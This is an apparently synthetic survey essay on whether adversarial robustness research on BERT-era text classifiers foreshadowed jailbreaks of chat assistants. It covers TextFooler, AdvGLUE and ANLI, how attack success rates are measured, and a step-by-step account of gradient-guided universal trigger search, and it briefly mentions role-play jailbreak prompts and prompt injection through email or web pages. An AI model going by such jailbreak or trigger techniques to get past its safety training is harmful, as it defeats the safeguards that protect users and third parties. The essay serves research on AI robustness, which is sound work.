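# Whether text robustness research before chat assistants predicted jailbreaks

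## Flipping a label and eliciting forbidden content

Adversarial robustness research studies how machine-learning models behave on inputs chosen to make them fail. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers working on text mostly attacked classifiers, models that assign a passage to a category, and counted an attack as successful when a slight rewording changed the category. After OpenAI released the chat assistant ChatGPT in November 2022, users soon found prompts that got it to write things OpenAI had trained it to refuse. People called these prompts jailbreaks.

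The earlier work gave reason to expect some kind of trouble. It is harder to say what kind or how much, because rewording a film review to flip a classifier's label is less like jailbreaking a chat assistant than the shared word "robustness" suggests.

### Attacks on classifiers

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the usual target. Its basic version has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text, and research teams then fine-tuned it for particular jobs by training it further on smaller collections of labelled examples. After fine-tuning on film reviews, BERT takes in a review and outputs only "positive" or "negative" with a confidence score. Pre-chat models, the language models that researchers studied before ChatGPT's release, were mostly BERT and its relatives, fine-tuned for tasks like this.

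Write f for the classifier, x for a text and y for its correct label, and suppose that the model starts out right, so that f(x) = y. A label-flip attack is a search for a second text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where Sim measures closeness in meaning and ε is the least closeness the rules allow. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gave nearly this definition, with the model's own first answer f(x) in place of y; the two versions agree whenever that first answer was correct. The similarity condition carries most of the weight. It stands in for the claim that y is still the right label for x′, and without that claim a changed answer would be no mistake at all.

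In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), BERT gives a negative label to a review that advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack instead. Changing "film" to "films" flips the label to positive, though no human reader would think the reviewer liked the film any better.

Jin and colleagues automated the search with a program called TextFooler. It ranks the words of a review by influence, deleting each in turn and measuring how far the classifier's confidence drops. Starting with the most influential word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by an automatic score, and tries the rest. The search ends if a substitute flips the label; otherwise the program keeps the one that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word.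 On film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, replacing about one word in six and querying the model an average of 166 times per review.

That drop is real only to the extent that the altered reviews kept their labels. Human raters gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time in a sample of 100 film reviews that Jin and colleagues had altered to fool an older type of network. Morris and colleagues used a stricter test, asking people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes had preserved the meaning. TextFooler's output averaged 3.28, below the 4 ("agree") they required. When they raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20%.

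### The argument over small changes

The insistence on small changes came from image recognition, where researchers had found that alterations to pixels too slight for a person to notice could change what a network saw in a picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attacker would ever be bound by such a rule. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

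- an indistinguishable change to an input the attacker did not choose;
- any change that preserves the content, however visible;
- any input that would not look suspicious to a person;
- any input that carries a required payload;
- any input whatever.

Gilmer and colleagues took their examples from ordinary crime and mischief. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can visibly crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers know the stream is illegal and only want to see the fight. A spammer writes the whole message from scratch and only needs to get the advertisement through. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face-recognition camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where the attacker's change had to be indistinguishable, and found none. Papers of the time often cited a subtly altered stop sign that misleads a self-driving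 car, but they replied that an attacker could knock the sign over. They also described an attacker who alters nothing and feeds in ordinary examples until the classifier gets one wrong. This attack works on any model with a non-zero error rate, and many of the published defences raised the error rate.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the joint paper, did not endorse part of this. He thought the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that research on small changes could still be useful as basic science. He and two colleagues had originally proposed the small-change problem for images as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would generalise. The joint paper acknowledges that by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to generalise to other kinds of attacker.

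Text researchers took up some of this. Morris and colleagues based their own list of constraints (on meaning, grammar, spelling distance and suspicion) on the 2018 categories, and treated the choice among them as dependent on the attacker's purpose. Chen (2022) raised the objection in the title of *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* and offered a new benchmark with more practical value. That paper appeared on 19 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT. So the field had seen that real attackers would ignore the small-change rule, but it had thought less about attackers who want something other than a wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues equated success with a labelling error, and added that if an attacker had an easier route to their goal, the whole game might be missing something important about security.

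### Attacks on chat assistants

A chat assistant begins as a model trained to predict the next word of a text, which is enough to make it write fluently. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the further training that developers then add. Instruction tuning uses tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes the model towards replies that human annotators prefer. The part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests is called safety training. In use, the application places markers around each message to show whose turn it is, and the model writes the next turn. Users can type anything in their own turn, but they cannot alter the markers or, normally, the model's earlier replies.

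Let g be a request that the developer has trained the model to refuse, p any prompt, and L(p) the model's reply. Let J be a judge, a person or another model, that returns 1 if the reply fulfils g and 0 if it does not. A jailbreak is any p for which

J(L(p); g) = 1.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in almost these terms, with p produced by transforming g, for example by adding a suffix or translating it into code. Carlini and colleagues had used a cruder judge that checked the output for a chosen toxic word. Neither version has an original text x that p must resemble.

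Suppose someone asks an assistant for instructions for a serious crime and it declines. The person asks again, this time claiming to be a researcher into the harms of language models who needs test cases of what a model should never say. Early attacks on ChatGPT took this form, according to Carlini and colleagues. The jailbreak has worked if the reply contains usable instructions. The new prompt may be many times longer than the old one, and nothing about it is hidden.

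Sometimes a model complies with a harmful request as written, which is a failure of safety training but hardly an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 hazardous requests, first as written and then reworked with eleven known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The baseline is probably high, because the team kept only requests that at least two models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening. Still, reporting only the 18.65% would credit the jailbreaks with many unsafe replies that the models gave without them.

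Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who might want to misuse an assistant. A malicious user wants the forbidden text for themselves and types to the machine in private, so the attack doesn't need stealth. A malicious third party works through somebody else's assistant, for instance by planting instructions in an email that the assistant will read while sorting an honest user's inbox. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, and it may have to look harmless to a person who glances at the email. In the 2018 scheme, a prompt injection can therefore fall among the non-suspicious inputs, while a jailbreak comes closest to having no constraint. When people ask whether the classifier work predicted jailbreaks, they are asking about attacks by a malicious user.

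### What separates the two attacks

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that adversarial research on language models has become harder to define, solve and evaluate, explains why a jailbreak prompt doesn't have to stay close to an original input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right, so an attacker has to keep the image close to the original. Harmful instructions are unwelcome whatever the user typed, so a jailbreaker can search all possible text, whereas TextFooler searches only for texts close to a given review. Researchers do set limits to keep experiments manageable. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) lists the choices a study should declare, including how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the attacker may change,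 which part of the prompt they control, and whether they must produce one exact string or anything that answers the request. These choices limit the attacker's effort but don't require the prompt to keep its original meaning. Some restriction on prompts is still needed because, as Rando and colleagues point out, a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied would satisfy a careless judge but reveal nothing.

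A sentiment classifier has two possible answers, one of them right, while an assistant can refuse, steer the user towards something safe, or comply, each in many different wordings. Some researchers think this helps the defender. They argue that an image classifier must recognize guacamole without ever labeling a cat as guacamole, whereas an assistant only has to avoid explaining how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues report this view but are unconvinced, because an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. Flipping a label and eliciting forbidden content would be more similar problems if refusal worked inside the model like a two-way classification, which experiments can test.

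Judging whether an attack succeeded is also different. A program can compare a classifier's two labels, leaving doubt mainly about whether the rewording kept the text's meaning, whereas with an assistant the doubt is about whether the reply counts as a success. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any reply that is not an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt, and some require that the reply achieve the harmful purpose. Replies often fall in between, for example by opening with a disclaimer and then supplying the material. The MLCommons benchmark therefore gives one score for whether the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and another for whether it gives actionable help, so a reply can condemn a crime and still count as assistance with it.

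An attacker who flips a classifier's label benefits only through the system that acts on the label, as when a spam message reaches an inbox or a banned video gets past a filter. Getting a film review misclassified brings no such benefit. A jailbreaker wants the text itself, so the model's competence matters in a way it never did for label flips. A poor classifier can produce a wrong label as well as a good one, but a model that lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon can't help with one even if it complies. Under a strict judge, which counts only useful answers as successes, a small model may therefore look safer than a large one only because it knows less. Under a lenient judge, this difference disappears because useless answers also count. Any comparison of jailbreaks across model sizes has to account for this effect, which the classifier literature had no reason to consider.

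### Access, transfer and success rates

Both literatures classify attackers by what they can see of the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and its gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. A black-box attack uses only the model's replies. These terms have kept roughly the same meaning. TextFooler was a black-box attack, although it also used the classifier's confidence scores. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, lets its black-box attacker see the text of the replies, including refusals, and practice on a substitute model. The survey excludes attackers who can retrain the model or write the opening words of its reply.

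In a transfer attack, an attacker finds an input that fools a substitute model and then uses it on another model. When Jin and colleagues tried this with film reviews that had fooled one of three classifiers, the other two still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. Attacks transferred better on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the other models' accuracy on the altered sentences was between 49% and 68%.

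Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage when attackers must commit to an attack before the defender builds the model, because the defender can train on samples of that attack. A static benchmark, which is a fixed set of test inputs, gives the defender this advantage. An adaptive attack removes it because the attack is designed or optimised against the specific model and defence. Testing with a strong adaptive attack is the only way to learn much about worst-case robustness, which is how a model performs on inputs an adversary has chosen to make it fail. Distribution shift is a natural change in the kind of text a model meets, and a model may cope with it but fail against an adversary, or the reverse.

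The figure that studies of both attacks report is the attack success rate, the share of attempted cases in which the attack works. Much hangs on what counts as a case. TextFooler's result on film reviews is a fall in accuracy of 74.5 percentage points, or, if one counts only the reviews BERT had right to begin with, a success rate of about 87%. For jailbreaks the usual unit is the forbidden request, and an attacker may get many tries at each. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and a rival 31% against the same model. The winning method had drawn 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising to the judge; the rival had drawn one. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability

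1 − (1 − p)^K,

so that a prompt which works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 392 tries with a probability of 98%. In their own experiment they sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, 50 times each at a highly random setting, and counted success on 83% of the requests with no jailbreak technique at all. Many of those requests were mild enough that answering them broke no reasonable policy, which flatters the number, but the effect of repetition is plain.

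The judge also adds error. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models are each jailbroken half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The judge's errors are more often false alarms on one model and missed successes on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A success rate reported without its denominator, budget and judge is therefore very hard to interpret, and even harder to compare with another.

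### Four things the earlier work might have predicted

"Classifiers were easy to fool, so chat assistants would be too" runs together several claims that need different evidence.

One prediction is that successful attacks would exist at every size of model. This is a weak prediction, because a single working prompt per model confirms it, and it would be surprising if no such prompt existed among all possible text.

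A stronger claim is that increasing a model's size would not by itself reduce the attack success rate to zero, though it might lower it. A proper test would compare models of different sizes with similar training, using the same attack and the same budget.

A further claim is that models that resist label flips better would also resist jailbreaks better. Testing this requires measuring both kinds of robustness in the same models and comparing the rankings. General evidence that classifiers and chat assistants are both vulnerable can't settle it.

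Finally, the methods might carry over. These include search procedures for finding attacks, such as TextFooler's, and defenses, chiefly adversarial training, in which developers train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them. When Jin and colleagues tried this on BERT, its accuracy on film reviews under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

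## AdvGLUE and the evidence on size from BERT-era models

Of the four predictions, the one about size seems to have the most quantitative evidence. In the years before ChatGPT, researchers kept testing newer and bigger models on adversarial text, and the models kept failing. These results don't fully justify the conclusion that scale had brought little worst-case robustness, largely because few of the studies compared a small model with a large one of the same kind.

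### Building AdvGLUE

GLUE is a set of English-language tests that researchers used to compare models in the BERT years, and by 2021 the best models scored above 90 out of 100. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of five GLUE tasks. One task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and another is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The other three are inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

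AdvGLUE draws on 14 attacks. Five alter words. These include TextFooler and others that introduce typos ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish") or use BERT to suggest replacements. Another five paraphrase whole sentences or add irrelevant material to them, such as a random web address. The other four are collections of examples that people wrote, either individually or with templates.

An automatic attack needs a model to search against, and Wang and colleagues used three: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on much more text. Wang and colleagues kept an altered example only if it fooled all three. They then removed word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, and from each sentence-level attack they kept the versions closest to the original by an automatic similarity score.

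Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. To qualify, a worker had to get at least 85% of a batch of practice examples right. An example was kept if at least four of the five workers gave it its original label. Wang and colleagues considered the distracting additions and the human-written examples valid already, so they did not filter them this way. The finished test set has 4,978 examples.

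Six models, fine-tuned on the ordinary GLUE training data, then took the test. The scores are averages over the five tasks.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

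ELECTRA-large had the best ordinary score and the second-worst adversarial score. Its low adversarial score came mostly from two inference tasks, where it got only 15% to 23% right. On film reviews it did as well as RoBERTa-large. BERT-large scored below random guessing on every task.

### What the ranking can't settle

BERT-large scored below chance on yes-or-no questions because the examples had been selected for fooling models like it. The BERT-large in the table was fine-tuned separately from the model that Wang and colleagues attacked, but the two were closely related, and every example from the automatic word-level attacks was included because it fooled a BERT and two kinds of RoBERTa. AdvGLUE is therefore close to an attack aimed at those two families. For T5 or DeBERTa, it is a static benchmark of transfer attacks, and an adaptive attack on DeBERTa would probably have lowered its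 score of 60.86, though by an unknown amount.

Wang and colleagues point out that ELECTRA-large did worse than RoBERTa-large even though no ELECTRA model was used to select the examples. This is decent evidence that several architectures share these weaknesses, but it doesn't make the ranking fair.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of size. It has one model from each of six families, and they differ in training data, training method and architecture. Five are called "large" and one "XXLarge", but ALBERT-XXLarge stores fewer parameters than BERT-large because its layers share weights, and it still scores 25 points higher. RoBERTa-large beats BERT-large by more than 16 points with the same architecture. Parameter count therefore explains little of the difference between these models.

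### People as attackers

Some of AdvGLUE's hardest examples came from the earlier *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which paid crowd workers to fool an inference model by hand. A worker saw a short passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither) and wrote a statement that fit the label, hoping the model would choose a different one. After each try the worker saw the model's probabilities and could write another statement, up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. When a statement fooled the model, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. One passage described the assassination of a Mexican journalist. The worker wrote that another individual had "laid waste to" him, which was definitely correct given the passage, but the model chose a different label.

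The collection, known as ANLI, grew over three rounds. Workers attacked BERT-large in the first round, then RoBERTa models whose training included the examples from all earlier rounds. The models became harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the statements workers submitted to 8.1%, then rose slightly to 8.6% when the passages began to include news, fiction and court transcripts. The average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Still, untrained people were beating the best models of the day in a few minutes.

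ANLI also shows how much selection can distort a ranking, because each round's test set holds only statements that had fooled that round's model. Nie and colleagues tested a BERT and a RoBERTa, both trained only on ordinary inference data, on all three rounds. On the round that workers wrote against BERT, BERT scored 0, by design, and RoBERTa scored 47.6%. On the two rounds they wrote against RoBERTa, BERT did better, scoring about 29% on each, while RoBERTa scored 25.4% and 22.1%. AdvGLUE's ranking might also have looked different if Wang and colleagues had used DeBERTas to search for their examples.

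Training on ANLI helped somewhat. With all three rounds in the training data, BERT reached 49.3% on the ANLI test set, RoBERTa 53.7% and XLNet, another large model of the period, 55.1%. Guessing gives 33%, and the same models scored between 86% and 91% on a standard inference test. AdvGLUE includes 193 ANLI items. The six models in the table above had not trained on ANLI, and all scored below chance on those items, from 13% for BERT-large to 27% for ELECTRA-large and ALBERT-XXLarge. Large models clearly failed on attacks that people had checked, but neither project tested smaller versions of the same models.

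### Small and large models of one family

*EFSG* (Di Giovanni and Brambilla, 2020) compared two sizes of the same model: BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and BERT-large, with 340 million. On CoLA, where the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, the attack starts with a string of nine random words. The program makes 5,000 mutated copies and has the classifier score each one. It is more likely to select high-scoring copies as parents, and it mixes their words to make the next generation. After 125 generations, BERT-base classified "round dog students loved the phrase over waffles arrived" as grammatical with high confidence. On MRPC, where the model classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing, the program keeps one real sentence fixed and evolves nonsense that the model will classify as its paraphrase.

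The attacker here may submit anything, as with a jailbreak. There is no original text to stay close to, so this is not strictly a label flip.

Di Giovanni and Brambilla tested other models on the nonsense they had evolved against BERT-base. New fine-tunings of BERT-base misclassified 99% of it on CoLA and 97% on MRPC. BERT-large misclassified 84% and 77%. RoBERTa-base, which is about the size of BERT-base, misclassified 48% and 46%. Better pre-training at the smaller size therefore helped much more than tripling the parameters, which brought only a modest improvement. Even that improvement was inconsistent, since BERT-large accepted more sentences with high confidence than BERT-base did on almost every set of CoLA nonsense.

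Those results are for transferred attacks, and the direct attacks went differently. When Di Giovanni and Brambilla ran the search against each model on CoLA, BERT-large was about as easy to fool as BERT-base. RoBERTa, which had best resisted the transferred attacks, gave the nonsense higher scores than either BERT model did. On MRPC, the search found nothing that fooled BERT-large or RoBERTa. But that search used a single fixed sentence, and with three of six other fixed sentences it couldn't fool BERT-base either, so the failures may be due more to the search than to the models.

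Two later papers, which share authors, used BERT models from a wider range of sizes. In *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) attacked models that answer questions about a passage, typically by replacing five words of the passage. They measured exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. After the attack, exact match was 11.82% for the smallest BERT (2 layers), 13.26% and 13.31% for two sizes in between, and 14.25% for BERT-large (24 layers). Li and colleagues concluded that deeper models are better protected.

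This comparison deserves little weight, though. The gap is under two and a half points, and the paper gives no scores by size from before the attack. A two-layer BERT presumably answers far fewer questions correctly to start with. If so, BERT-large lost more to the attack than the tiny model did. The numbers also show signs of error. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, so it should never be lower than exact match, but it is lower at every size. The results for BERT-medium are also identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for BERT-base.

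Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) attacked classifiers that assign an emotion to a short text. They succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest BERT, changing 5.7% of the words, and 97.5% of the time against BERT-medium, changing 7.0%. They also report a 9.2% success rate for a size in between, which is almost certainly a misprint. Because the attack nearly always worked, its success rates could reveal little difference between sizes, though it had to change slightly more words against the larger model.

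### From 60 million to 13 billion parameters

The evidence that size helps comes mainly from Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three families of open models, Google's T5 and Meta's OPT and Llama, on five classification tasks. Their white-box attack uses the model's gradients to find an influential word, collects near-synonyms, and substitutes the one that moves the model's internal representation of the text furthest in the direction that increases its error. It then repeats the process on the altered text. Because the search runs afresh on every model, no model benefits from being unlike the one used to create the attacks, as T5 and DeBERTa may have done on AdvGLUE.

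The attack success rates below are for the smallest and largest model in each family. Each rate is a percentage of the texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

| Task | T5, 60M to 11B | OPT, 125M to 13B | Llama, 7B to 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 84.9 to 66.0 | 23.0 to 15.0 | 13.5 to 13.0 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 73.0 to 76.7 | 15.9 to 18.5 | 15.3 to 15.7 |
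| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 95.9 to 92.0 | 21.8 to 11.6 | 11.0 to 11.9 |
| News topics (AG News) | 58.1 to 15.3 | 25.9 to 18.1 | 21.6 to 17.7 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 59.5 to 11.1 | 27.9 to 20.2 | 23.3 to 26.6 |

On the two topic tasks, the largest T5 was several times harder to fool than the smallest, which is a real effect of scale. On short film reviews and paraphrase, the larger T5 models gained almost nothing. Some rates did not change steadily with size. T5's rate on short reviews rose to 94% at 770 million parameters and then fell, while OPT's fell to 10.4% at 6.7 billion and then jumped at 13 billion. Llama's rate barely changed, but its two sizes differ by less than a factor of two.

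Two of the figures for the 11-billion-parameter T5 are doubtful. Yang and colleagues give its attack success rate on long reviews as both 66.0% and 47.5%, and their accuracies for AG News imply a rate of about 8%, not 15.3%. Using the lower figure in either case would make size look more helpful. They also used the long reviews to attack Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. The success rate also fell with size, from 89.7% to 66.0%, although Flan-T5 was easier to fool than plain T5 at four of the five sizes.

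Model family mattered more than size. On long reviews, the attack succeeded 23% of the time against the smallest OPT model and 66% of the time against the largest T5 model, which has 88 times as many parameters. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to OPT's architecture, but their attack may also suit T5 better. They used only one method, and a low success rate can come from either a robust model or a poorly suited attack.

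Other results point the opposite way. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) tests models that detect misinformation and compares them by the most successful attack on each. On every task but one, BERT was more robust than Google's much larger Gemma models, which have 2 and 7 billion parameters. On fact-checking, the best attack on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma scored 27% higher than the best on BERT. BERT and Gemma differ in more than size, as do the models compared on AdvGLUE, but the smaller Gemma was also less vulnerable than the larger one on fact-checking and rumour detection. Accuracy on unaltered text almost always improved with size.

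### A result about unfamiliar text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, reported that larger models are not necessarily more robust. The finding concerns distribution shift, though out of context it can read as a finding about attacks. They trained a model on one kind of text and tested it on another that occurs naturally, such as short film reviews by critics and then long ones by the public, or reviews of American restaurants and then of Japanese ones. They deliberately excluded adversarial examples, citing Gilmer and colleagues' argument that such examples often have little to do with real-world performance.

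The gap between a model's score on familiar text and its score on unfamiliar text stayed the same as BERT and ALBERT grew. A larger model can have the same gap and still be more accurate on both kinds of text. The study's main finding was encouraging. When the source of the text changed, an older type of network lost more than 35% of its performance at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, while RoBERTa improved slightly. RoBERTa also held up better than BERT-large, which Hendrycks and colleagues attributed to its larger and more varied training data.

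### Did the attacks cheat?

Much of the evidence so far comes from programs that swap words. Jin and colleagues had presented TextFooler's swaps as preserving meaning and grammar, but Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four word-swapping attacks, including TextFooler, on BERT-base and showed people individual substitutions with a few words of context on either side. Raters used a scale from 1 to 7 to indicate whether they agreed that each change preserved the fragment's meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions averaged above 5, "somewhat agree". The figure was 3% for BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT's own guesses at a missing word.

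An attack usually changes several words. Let q be the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. If the substitutions are independent, the share of successful attacks in which every change is acceptable is

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

When q is 0.24, a one-word attack is valid 24% of the time, a two-word attack about 6% and a three-word attack just over 1%. Hauser and colleagues estimated that roughly 4% of successful TextFooler attacks and 1% of successful BAE attacks are valid, which led to their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They calculated these estimates from ratings of single words, and nobody rated the whole texts.

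The standard is also strict, since a review can lose some of its meaning and still be negative. When Jin and colleagues asked people only for the label, 92% of the answers matched, and the gap between that figure and 4% comes mostly from the difference in the questions asked.

AdvGLUE's annotators fall somewhere in the middle, having rejected 50% to 70% of the examples they saw. According to the abstract, around 90% of the automatically generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but most of the removals happened before any annotator saw the text. Automatic filters took out 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to transfer between models or for changing too many words, and a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a valid attack on BERT. Of the examples that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% were rejected because people couldn't agree on a label, and another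 20% to 30% because the majority chose a new one. These examples were the milder alterations. Their rejection rate is high enough to make raw success rates unreliable, but it is well below 96%.

Hauser and colleagues also found a loophole in TextFooler. Each time it swaps a word, it compares the new text with the previous version rather than the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. Comparing with the original instead, at the same threshold, cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on restaurant and business reviews. Tightening the similarity limits as well cut the rates to 7.5% and 11.1%.

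### What survives

Every filter still lets some attacks through. Under the strictest limits that Hauser and colleagues tried, attacks still changed BERT-base's prediction on about one text in ten. Morris and colleagues applied their own stricter rules and found a success rate below 20% but above zero. In AdvGLUE, no automatic attack kept a success rate above 11% after filtering, counting only examples that fooled all three models and satisfied the annotators. The objection that attacks change a text's meaning hardly applies to ANLI, where people confirmed the labels, and it doesn't apply to word salad, which has no meaning to begin with. Attacks worked at every model size that anyone tried, and no model family became immune as it grew.

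The comparisons between model sizes are less reliable, because none of the studies that made them applied human checks as strict as AdvGLUE's or ANLI's. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a reviewer's remark that the fried pickles were good becomes "Fried marinated were good", and a waitress who messed up two orders now "eventhough up" two orders. Faulty swaps may even lower the better model's score. In the paraphrase task, a swap can make two sentences differ in meaning, and a model that correctly changes its answer is then counted as fooled. Some of the 92% failure rate of the 11-billion-parameter T5 on this task could therefore be correct answers. Nobody has separated these from real failures, so scale may have helped more than the raw rates suggest.

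Of these comparisons within a model family, only Di Giovanni and Brambilla's came out before ChatGPT, and its largest model was three times the size of its smallest. The studies that reach into the billions of parameters appeared when chat assistants were already in wide use. A researcher in 2022 therefore had plenty of examples of large models failing adversarial tests, but very little evidence on whether they failed less than small ones.

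## Early attacks that already sought harmful text

In 2016 Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after users goaded it into sending racist and sexual tweets. Those users typed whatever worked, without having to preserve an original text or flip a classifier's label. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used the case to argue that developers should search for such failures before release.

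From 2019, some text researchers also tried to make language models produce offensive text. Their attacks were more like jailbreaks than TextFooler was, though almost none of the models they attacked had been trained to refuse.

### A search guided by gradients

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for "universal triggers", short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text follows them. Finding a trigger takes one white-box search, after which anyone can paste it in front of any input, whereas TextFooler must run a new search for every review.

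Take a sentiment classifier f and an attacker who wants it to label positive reviews negative. Let t be a review, a the trigger, and L the loss, a number that is low when the classifier gives "negative" a high probability. The attacker wants the trigger a that minimises

average over all t of L(negative, f(a; t)),

where (a; t) is the trigger followed by the review. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word triggers, far too many to try, so the search relies on the gradient. Inside the model each word is a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient g indicates how the loss would change if those numbers moved slightly. The search has five steps:

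1. Fill the trigger with a neutral word such as "the", repeated, and put it in front of a batch of positive reviews.
2. Run the model on the batch and compute the average gradient g for each word of the trigger.
3. At the first position, score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and shortlist the best 20.
4. Put each shortlisted word into the trigger, measure the actual loss on the batch, and keep the word that gives the lowest.
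5. Do the same at the other positions, then repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

If the current word has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, the first-order approximation of the loss after the swap is

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g.

L(e) is the same for every candidate, so the score in step 3 is the dot product (e′ − e) · g, and lower is better. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose e = (1, 1), g = (0.4, −0.2) and the current loss is 2.0.

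| Candidate | Embedding e′ | Change e′ − e | Score | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 | 1.4 |
| B | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 2.2 |
| C | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 1.6 |

A looks best, and B would raise the loss. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change. If the actual loss were 1.7 with A and 1.5 with C, step 4 would keep C.

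Wallace and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary using a scoring rule from HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers. This ranking takes less computation than running the model once. A later method derived from their search produced the suffixes that jailbroke chat assistants in 2023.

### From wrong labels to racist text

A trigger of three unrelated words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The effect was larger on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for training and testing inference models. Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, the average accuracy of three models fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. They had used only two of those models to find the word, and the third model's accuracy fell the most.

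The attack worked partly because the models had learned a shortcut from SNLI. The most effective words were mostly ones that appear unusually often in the dataset with the label the models wrongly chose. On pairs that contradict each other, where no such shortcut was available, the attack was much weaker and lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points. Some of the words were also negations, which can change a sentence's meaning, so a few of the changed answers may be defensible.

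SQuAD, another collection, tests whether a model can answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. Wallace and colleagues chose a phrase about killing Americans as the target answer to all "why" questions, put it in front of each passage, and searched for surrounding words that would make a model pick it. Their abstract gives a success rate of 72%, but that figure is for a second model, which represents words differently from the one they had searched on. They reached it by deleting words from the trigger and querying the second model to see which version worked best. Before this tuning, the trigger succeeded on 49.7% of the 155 "why" questions with the second model and 31.6% with the first. The violent phrase alone succeeded on 12.9% with the second model and 0.6% with the first.

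An attacker might add harmful words to a web page that a search engine reads, so that the model only has to select them. Because the attack can come through a web page, it is a precursor of prompt injection.

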